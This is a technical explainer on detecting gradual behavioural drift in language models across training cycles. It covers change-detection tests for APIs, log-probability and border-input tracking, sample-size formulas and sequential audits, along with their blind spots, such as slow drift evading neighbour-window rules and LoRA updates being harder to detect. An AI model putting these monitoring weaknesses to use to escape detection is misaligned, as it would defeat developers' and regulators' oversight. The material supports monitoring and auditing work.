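# Detecting Gradual Drift in Language-Model Outputs Across Training Cycles

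## Drift, training cycles and what a monitor measures

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and the company that makes it usually keeps training it after release to fix complaints or add abilities. Each new version replaces the old one, often under the same name, and can behave a little differently. If these differences accumulate in the same direction, the model's behavior can end up far from where it started without anyone noticing a single change. Detecting this drift is mostly a statistical problem, because whoever monitors the model has one noisy measurement per version and must decide when the series shows a real change.

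*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two typical monitors, the parties that watch a model for drift. One is a development team that keeps fine-tuning a deployed model and wants to know about drastic shifts in areas it did not mean to change. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and worries that later updates or intentional modifications will change it. The regulator can send prompts through an API (the interface that lets outside software query a model) but cannot inspect its internals. Both monitors can give prompts to each version of the model, score the answers and compare them, but only the developer can also examine the training records.

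### Where successive versions come from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training, often combining many small adjustments that engineers had first tested separately.

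One such round of further training or retraining is a training cycle, and the model at the end of the cycle is a version. Cycles can be far shorter than OpenAI's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), runs a suite of tests, and deploys the updated model.

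In that scheme, each version is trained from the weights of the last. The alternative is to return to a common base model and train again from there, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on the same open-source model as Composer 2. The choice matters for monitoring because continued training starts each cycle with the changes the last one made to the weights. Retraining from the base discards those changes, though the training data or rewards may reintroduce them.

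### What can move a behaviour

Drift is often unintended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken safety training.

A model's own outputs can also reinforce a change when they are reused as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how metaphors about goblins and similar creatures became more common over several model generations. A reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain these metaphors. The model then used them more often during training, engineers reused some of those answers as training examples, and the model became even more likely to use them.

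The remaining possibility is deliberate steering, by an insider who controls data or rewards or by an outsider whose material reaches the training set.

An observer who sees only a model's answers cannot tell these causes apart, because a rate that climbs from 10% to 12% looks the same whatever caused it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *The Moving Target*, their audit of open-source models. Successive releases differed in training data, tuning and sometimes size all at once, so the audit shows that scores moved but not why. OpenAI traced the increase in goblin mentions by examining the training process. Its researchers compared outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks, and found that one reward, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. A regulator with only API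 access could have established that the mentions were increasing, but little more.

### Why one version gives different answers

An unchanged model will often give different answers to the same question. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the answer repeats exactly, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

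Even with random sampling turned off, the same model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computer arithmetic rounds. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such small discrepancies can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on token probabilities was negligible near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain.

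Detecting drift requires knowing how much two measurements of the same model will differ. Kaplan measured this with a null test that put the same 180 questions twice to each of 40 unchanged model configurations. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs.

### Behaviour rates, drift and noise

The quantity to follow is the behaviour rate, the share of a model's answers to a stated set of prompts that show a stated behaviour. When there are thousands of answers, a second language model usually scores them. Kaplan argues that a scorer with constant biases makes the same errors before and after a change, so the errors cancel in the comparison unless the scorer cannot detect any of the change. This argument fails if the scorer is replaced partway through the series.

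Drift is a change in a behaviour rate that keeps the same direction over several cycles. A jump happens in one cycle and then stays. (Kaplan uses "drift" for any difference between a modified model and its reference, so his figures can describe either.)

In a hypothetical example, a model shows some behaviour in 10% of its answers, and then the true rate starts rising by 0.2 percentage points per training cycle. It reaches 10.2% after one cycle, 11% after five, 12% after ten and 20% after fifty. The monitor scores 5,000 answers from each version.

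At the starting rate, 500 of the 5,000 answers should show the behaviour, but the count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 21 answers (0.42 percentage points). One cycle of drift adds 10 answers, which is less than half the standard deviation, so a version whose true rate has gone up will quite often measure lower than the one before it.

That scatter is sampling noise, the error in a measured rate that comes from scoring only a finite number of answers. Halving it takes four times as many answers, provided the answers are independent. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases but counts the six as one unit, because a model's answers to them tend to agree. Five thousand answers to a few dozen questions would carry much less information than five thousand independent answers.

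Two versions can also differ in their true rates without any trend, because each training run comes out slightly differently. This is version noise, and scoring more outputs does not remove it. Fan and colleagues saw scores change between releases by several times what sampling would explain, and nearly half of the changes were decreases. A real series contains version noise, which the bare example leaves out.

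### Changes that are not drift across versions

Much of the literature uses "drift" for a change that happens within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as a model's tendency to move gradually away from its provider-specified personality during an interaction. This drift depends on both the subject and the length of the conversation. In simulated conversations, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding and writing, and moved furthest from it when discussing therapy and philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found sizeable shifts in 17 of them. A monitor who compares opening replies from one version with fiftieth replies from the next will confuse drift within a conversation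 with change between versions, so conversation length has to stay fixed along with the prompts.

Users change too. OpenAI remarked in 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Any behaviour that depends on the topic would have changed its rate in live traffic over that year even if the model had not changed. This effect can be large. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy personality, an option users could select, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. If the share of Nerdy responses had doubled to 5%, goblin mentions per response would have risen by about two thirds with the same model. When the company withdrew the option, the rate in one of its models fell. Live traffic shows what users receive, but its rates can shift because of changes in either the model or its users, so a behaviour rate is defined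 for a stated set of prompts.

The software between the weights and the user can also change a model's outputs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model in June and in August under a pinned checkpoint, so the model identifier, and supposedly the weights, stayed the same. One component of the bias it measured had halved, while a related one had not changed. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed. Whether a model reasons first can matter a great deal. In one of Kaplan's experiments, harmful fine-tuning made no detectable difference to a model's answers with reasoning switched on, but a 30-point difference with it off. A monitor has to record such settings and hold them constant where possible, and even then a shift in the answers does not prove that anyone retrained the model.

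### Three questions that need different tests

*Has the model changed at all?* Here any difference counts, in any kind of answer. A simple measure for systems that choose among a few outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human, comes from *RADE* (2026):

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

D is the probability that version t and version t+1 produce different outcomes for the same request x. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, since the new outcome may be better, but someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes differ. When answers involve chance, D can be above zero even if the model hasn't changed. If every prompt in the running example draws out the behaviour with probability 10%, two sets of answers from the same version will disagree on 18% of the prompts on average (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). D also misses changes in what an answer says when the type of outcome stays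 the same.

A model's outputs can change without changing how often it shows a particular behaviour. A new version might write longer sentences and use different examples while still showing the behaviour 10% of the time. If 3% of requests go from answer to refusal and another 3% go the other way, the refusal rate stays the same even though many outcomes differ. Richter and colleagues therefore score every answer between 0 and 1 for the behaviour, and test whether the distribution of scores has moved by more than a chosen tolerance. Their regulator might set the tolerance at zero, while a team in the middle of development would want to allow some change. The behaviour has to be specific. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven dimensions of conduct did not move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

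Comparing two versions cannot show whether a rate has kept moving in one direction. If the rate is 10% at the start and 12% ten cycles later, it could have risen in ten equal steps or in a single jump in the fourth cycle. Only the measurements in between distinguish the two, so the monitor has to combine evidence across cycles. Running an ordinary test afresh on every new version is a poor substitute, because each run adds another chance of a false positive.

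### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a missed change is a real change that raises no alarm. Sensitivity is the probability that the test raises an alarm for a change of a stated size, and it means little without that size. Kaplan sets the probability at 80% and reports the smallest change his test would detect that often, so the test has a 20% chance of missing a change of exactly that size.

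For a monitor who tests every cycle, the natural measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of cycles between false alarms when nothing has changed. The monitor in the running example accepts an average run length of 100 cycles. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate, here 1% per cycle. If each cycle carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 cycles is 63%. The time between false alarms depends on how often the developer updates the model. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, a false alarm would occur about every three weeks. At GPT-4o's pace of five updates a year, one would occur every twenty years on average, so the monitor could use a much more sensitive test.

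Detection latency is the time from the start of a change to the alarm, in cycles or in days. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens it, but also shortens the average run length between false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a simulated series whose mean shifts after 500 observations by a tenth of the standard deviation of a single observation, which is far too small to see by eye. They run a CUSUM on the series, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift. With a threshold of 1, the CUSUM would react much sooner, but on the same data it gives a false alarm at observation 112, well before the shift.

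Their example is a jump, so the change stays the same size however long detection takes. Under drift, the rate keeps changing while evidence accumulates. If the alarm in the running example comes after 15 cycles, the behaviour rate has already risen from 10% to 13%, and that total change of 3 percentage points is the shift at detection. Those 15 cycles take about three days at Cursor's pace and three years at GPT-4o's.

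## Testing whether a model has changed at all

To find out whether a model has changed in any way, a monitor can collect answers to the same prompts at two times and compare them with a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution and differ only by chance. The monitor computes a number that grows as the sets become less alike, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, often 5% or 1%, the monitor raises an alarm.

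The hard part is choosing which statistic to compare between versions. Counting identical answers is of little use, because answers are long and rarely repeat word for word, even from the same version.

### Comparing the text of the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count partial matches instead. The monitor draws several answers to each prompt from the reference version and from the version under test. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token, so a pair of 50-token answers scores between 0 and 50. The distance between the two versions is then

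distance = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the new set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

This distance is one form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose two answers from the same version agree at 12 positions on average, while two answers from different versions agree at 11. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

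The monitor can use a permutation test to judge whether a distance of 2 is large. The test pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. Repeating this many times shows what distances chance alone can produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. A monitor who can still query the reference version can also draw pairs of fresh answer sets from it and compute the distance between the two sets in each pair.

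Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. They had each version continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia and drew an average of ten answers per snippet. Some of the altered models had quantized weights, which are stored at lower precision to save money. Others had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4%, though it did much worse on the mildest quantization.

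The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps on a set of 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia snippets.

A monitor who has a copy of the reference version can also use the probabilities it assigns to answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the monitor takes one answer per prompt from the model under test and about a hundred from the copy, then ranks them all by their probability under the copy. If the two models are the same, the single answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. This test would suit a developer, or a regulator who received the weights at certification, but not someone with only API access.

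### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities used to sample each token, usually as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to build a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x" as the prompt and request one token in reply. They ignore the returned token and use only the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates.

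These numbers fluctuate from request to request even when the model has not changed, because of the server effects that Thinking Machines described. The method therefore repeats the request, say ten times at each of two dates, and averages. For every candidate token i it computes the average log probability at the first date, aᵢ, and at the second, bᵢ. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens:

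S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If the averages for two tokens move from −0.40 to −0.43 and from −1.60 to −1.55, S is (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04. A permutation test again gives the p-value. It repeatedly shuffles the twenty replies, splits them into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.04 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

The reply to "x" can reveal a change in, for example, how a model handles medical questions, because fine-tuning usually adjusts all the weights at once. This slightly shifts the probabilities of almost every output, including ones unrelated to the training data.

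### How small a change the tests can detect

To compare methods on small changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model, from barely altered to ruined. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, each on one example from a collection of real conversations. Others have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. The researchers applied this to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights (Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which gave 290 variants.

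Each method's score is its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of real changes a test catches against its false alarm rate, at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it is the probability that comparing the original with a variant gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. A test that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

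The third method in the comparison, MMLU-ALG, asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and checks whether the model's accuracy on each has moved.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test (sent / received) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

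The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and a monitor that sends each prompt once an hour, so collecting the ten replies for one side of a test takes ten hours.

The overall AUC depends on the mix of variants, and most of the gap between methods comes from the subtle ones. When weights were deleted, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only after about half were gone. The algebra questions reached it with a sixteenth deleted, and log-probability tracking with a thousandth or less. According to the paper, log-probability tracking can reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. However, the intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the table is better evidence that log-probability tracking is cheap than that it outperforms the algebra questions overall.

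All three methods did worse on LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers, which the software combines with them. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that LoRA is harder to detect simply because it changes the model less. In the smallest Qwen model, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them roughly as far as one ordinary step. The benchmark compares the two kinds of training after equal numbers of steps at the same low learning rate, which may not mean equal amounts of learning.

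A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms. Someone who tests a model every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so a p-value threshold of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. Only the part of the ROC curve with very low false-alarm rates matters for this use, but the AUC averages over the whole curve.

### Why nearly tied tokens are so sensitive

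Most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to the 710 endpoints (each one provider's address for one model) they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned them. Much of the same group then developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which needs only the text of the reply (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

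The reason for seeking out ties lies in how temperature works. A model gives each token a score, and if the leading token is ahead of its only rival by d, the software picks the leader with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token comes up half the time, whatever the temperature. Now suppose that a small update moves the lead from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leader's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take a huge number of replies to notice. At 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. A prompt that used to give two different answers now gives one.

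The same update is invisible on an ordinary prompt. If the top token's logit lead over the second token shrinks from 2 to 1.99, the model still chooses the top token almost every time at a low temperature.

The paper proves this in general, for any number of tokens, by calculating how large the effect of a small change in the weights is compared with the random scatter of the replies. For two tokens, its formula for this signal-to-noise ratio reduces to

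signal-to-noise = δ × √(p(1 − p)) / T

where δ is the change in the lead. In a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio is δ/(2T) and grows without limit as the temperature falls. With a clear leader, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero much faster than T does, and the ratio vanishes.

Border inputs, where the top scores are tied or nearly tied, are easy to find. Scores are continuous in theory, which should rule out exact ties, but computers round them, and the server effects described earlier can tip a near-tie either way even at temperature zero. The method sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that don't always get the same reply. It then collects 50 replies to each as a reference. To check for a change, it sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the shares of the different replies have moved from the reference.

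Three replies per prompt is a small sample, but using several prompts makes up for it. If an unchanged model splits evenly between two tokens, it gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand.

On an extended TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year, enough to send all fifteen requests every hour. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that budget and 0.88 with a budget of $67. Border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking was slightly better, but border inputs work without access to probabilities.

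### Tests on commercial endpoints

All of these results come from changes that the researchers made themselves. On a commercial API, the truth is usually unknown.

Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using Meta's published Llama weights as a reference. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints that offered Llama models against these weights, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

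The log-probability study instead looked for changes over time, without a published reference. It tested 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Because hourly tests create many chances for a false alarm, the researchers used a much stricter rule than a p-value threshold. Each hour, they computed S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

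This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

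Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 flagged changes were real or how many changes the rule missed. It probably missed many small ones, because an S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the candidate tokens typically changed by a factor of 2.7, which is very large compared with the effect of one fine-tuning step. The field study is therefore less sensitive than the benchmark. The rule also compares only neighbouring days, so it could miss a slow change that never makes two neighbouring windows look different.

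The 2026 paper's results for 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, come from a search for border inputs, not for model changes. With up to 1,000 candidate prompts, the search found at least one border input for 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 candidates and some extra spending on models that reason before answering, it found at least one for 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see its first token.

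The monitoring checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. A change counted only if the replies stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief glitches but delays confirmation by at least four days. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, independently supports one of the eight changes. It shows that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model that Together AI announced six days earlier.

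In one confirmed case, the method detected the replacement of an entire model in real use. Its ability to detect small updates has so far been tested only on the benchmark.

Border inputs also have a drawback for long-term monitoring. A change that breaks the ties leaves the prompts unable to detect later changes, and as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out, the monitor may then have to find new ones. That paper's system keeps one fixed set of prompts for all models, so the same measurements can continue after a change.

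### What the alarm leaves out after retraining

These tests are designed to detect any difference, and a training cycle always produces one. At Cursor, a perfectly sensitive test would correctly flag a change about every five hours, but the company would already know that the model had changed.

A test that detects a change does not show which behaviour changed. Training on computer code detectably changes how a model continues Wikipedia articles, so a difference can appear on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the training.

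An alarm also doesn't show the direction of a change, because both S and the distance between sets of answers ignore which way the answers differ. In the running example, the alarm would look the same whether the first cycle moved the behaviour rate up to 10.2% or down to 9.8%. Two alarms in a row might therefore mean two changes in the same direction, or a change and its reversal.

There is only weak evidence that the size of a difference in outputs shows whether it matters. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a set of programming problems, differences in the text explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs produced very different text with nearly the same accuracy, often because both models failed almost every problem, but in different ways. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study was also probably harmless. The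 names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

When outputs drift, the model may not have changed. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether companies that resell access to models are supplying the model they advertise. They ask the model for simple choices, such as a random number or colour, and compare how often each option comes up. With five such questions and 250 requests, they could usually tell 16 recent models apart. But changing the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) or the sampling settings could also trigger an alarm when the model was the same, and the test cannot show which change caused the alarm.

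Still, the tests are useful when the monitor doesn't know that the model has been updated. A regulator who certified one version can run a cheap test every hour and investigate only when it raises an alarm. If the outputs jump clearly, the tests also show when, which narrows down the possible causes. For the pinned model whose moral judgments shifted between June and August, hourly checks could have shown whether the outputs jumped on a particular day. If they did, the provider could look up what it deployed that day.

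Knowing when a model changed also matters for drift monitoring, because a behaviour rate describes a single version. If a provider replaces the model while the monitor is still collecting its 5,000 answers, the measured rate mixes the two versions. A change test run during collection can detect the replacement, and the monitor can then discard the answers from before or after it.

Monitoring a particular behaviour requires a less general test. Gao and colleagues note that their test also works if a pass-or-fail check of each answer replaces the token-by-token comparison. It then detects only differences in how often answers pass.

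## Measuring a small change in one behaviour

A pass-or-fail check on every answer gives each version a behaviour rate. The number of answers mostly determines how large a gap between two measured rates must be to count as evidence of a change.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the true rates of the two versions are p₁ and p₂, and the monitor scores n independent answers from each. The measured difference scatters around the true difference with a standard deviation (the standard error, SE) of

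SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

If the true rates are equal, the measured difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. A monitor who accepts that false-alarm rate puts the alarm line there. A true difference exactly on the line would trigger the alarm only half the time, because half of the measurements would fall short of it. To be caught 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

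n = (zα + zβ)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where zα is the distance from zero to the alarm line (1.96 here) and zβ is the extra distance that the chosen sensitivity requires (0.84 here), both in standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general form of this formula for language models. The smallest change that Kaplan counts as detectable is the same 2.8 standard errors.

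For a behaviour that starts at 10%, the formula gives:

| Increase (percentage points) | Cycles of drift in the running example | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 356,000 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 14,700 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 25 | 680 |

With 5,000 answers per version, as in the running example, the smallest increase the test can reliably detect is about 1.7 points, and drift takes nine cycles to produce an increase that large. Comparing neighbouring versions with 5,000 answers each is close to useless, because the test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an unchanged model, and about one alarm in six would wrongly indicate a decrease. Detecting one cycle of drift at the stricter false-alarm rate of 1% per cycle requires about 530,000 answers.

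Ordinary evaluations are far smaller than this. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, but that figure comes from an example where the aim is to detect a 3-point difference.

The starting rate also affects how many answers are needed, because rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per version, while detecting the same half-point increase from 10% would take about 58,000. In his experiments, 30 questions in six paraphrases each could reveal a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models at 85% and 63%, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points. But a model at 95% has little room to move up, so a monitor can barely measure an increase.

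### Giving both versions the same prompts

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both versions get the same prompts, their results will usually be correlated, because a prompt that often draws out the behaviour in one version tends to do so in the next. Taking the difference prompt by prompt removes much of the variation that arises because some prompts draw out the behaviour more often than others. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by 2 × Cov(x₁, x₂)/n, where x₁ and x₂ are the two versions' probabilities of showing the behaviour on the same prompt.

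Suppose the 10% rate in the running example comes entirely from a fifth of the prompts, each of which draws out the behaviour half the time. The variance per prompt is 0.18 without pairing. The covariance is 0.04, so pairing lowers the variance to 0.10. The number of prompts needed to detect a single cycle of drift falls from 356,000 to about 196,000, and the smallest increase that 5,000 prompts can detect falls from 1.7 points to about 1.3. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of drawing out the behaviour, pairing would not reduce the variance.

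The gain is often about this large on real evaluations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. These evaluations tested ability, mostly in coding and mathematics, so the gain could differ for a behaviour such as flattery.

### Why repeated answers are worth less than new prompts

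It is easier to ask one prompt ten times than to write ten prompts. However, the variance of a single measured rate is

variance = (V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers to each, V is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Repetition reduces only the W term. In the example above, V is 0.04 and W is 0.05. If the monitor collects 5,000 answers by asking 500 prompts ten times each, they carry as much information as single answers to 1,000 different prompts.

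This calculation applies when the prompts represent a wider population, such as all medical questions. Wang points out that someone who cares only about one set of questions can ignore V. Each repeated answer then counts as a full observation, but the result applies only to those questions.

Pairing also makes repetition more useful, because most of V cancels. The remaining variation between prompts is in how much the behaviour has changed, and Wang found that this is usually smaller than the noise in the answers. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the standard error from the choice of questions was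 only about a sixth of the standard error from single answers. Successive versions of one model are also closely related, so asking each prompt several times should help there too.

Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated answers. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times what it would be if the questions were independent. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can take some of this into account. It uses simulation to estimate how many prompts are needed when the two models tend to succeed on the same ones.

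Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce scatter when measuring a rate. Lowering it also makes border inputs very sensitive to any change. At temperature zero, a one-word answer with a probability of 60% appears every time, and one with a probability of 40% never does, so a rise from 20% to 30% on one prompt would not show up. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and one, the average rate goes from 67% to 75% just because the temperature changed. When the first token settles whether an answer shows the behaviour, and the API returns probabilities, it is better to record the probability itself, which removes all the noise from sampling answers.

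### Running the monitor on an unchanged model

The false-alarm rate is 5% only if the answers are as independent as the formula assumes and nothing except the model can affect the result. To check the rate with an A/A test, the monitor runs the complete procedure many times, each time on two sets of answers from the same version, and counts the alarms, all of which are false.

Kaplan's null test is an A/A test in which 40 unchanged configurations answered every question twice. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it produced two false alarms on questions about self-interest (whether the model takes more resources or influence than its task needs), one on questions about accepting oversight, and none on harmful requests. These results are reassuring but imprecise, since two alarms in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor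 in the running example has a rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without an alarm. Each run compares two sets of 5,000 answers, so 300 runs would require 3 million answers.

Repeatedly splitting one large pool of answers at random uses far fewer resources, but it misses any variation between days or servers. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Much of that may be sampling noise, because two runs of one configuration typically differed about as much, and the differences between servers were no longer significant once he excluded replies that took no position. Still, anyone monitoring for a shift of 1.7 points cannot assume that servers make no difference. The two halves of an A/A test should be as far apart in time, and on as varied a set of servers, as the real measurements will be. The test covers only one version,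 so it does not measure version noise.

If a real comparison raises no alarm, the monitor can still report how large a change it might have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the difference. If two versions in the running example had the same measured rate, that range would be about ±1 point, so the true difference could still be as large as five cycles of drift.

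### An audit that can stop at any time

The calculations so far assume that the monitor chooses n in advance. If the monitor instead checks the results as they arrive and stops once the gap seems convincing, every check adds another chance of a false alarm. The audit by Richter and colleagues allows the monitor to check after every batch.

The audit sends each prompt to both versions and scores the answers from 0 to 1. Let b be the score of the old version's answer and b′ the score of the new one's. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. The audit then computes a betting score for the prompt:

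S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the chosen tolerance. The audit keeps a number called wealth, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by S after each prompt. The name comes from treating the test as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

For a yes-or-no behaviour with a tolerance of zero, φ might be 0.1 for an answer without the behaviour and −0.1 for an answer with it. If only the new version shows the behaviour on a prompt, S is 1.2 and wealth grows by 20%. If only the old version shows it, S is 0.8, and if the two versions agree, S is 1. For an unchanged model, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so S averages 1 and wealth does not tend to grow. If the behaviour's rate has doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers are independent, the new version alone shows it on 18% of prompts and the old version alone on 8%. Wealth then grows by about 1.5% per prompt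 and reaches 20 after roughly 200 prompts.

The audit must fix φ before it has access to the scores it bets on, because choosing φ afterwards would always allow a winning bet, even between identical models. After each batch, the audit retrains the network on all the scores so far, so that the next bets favour differences that have already appeared.

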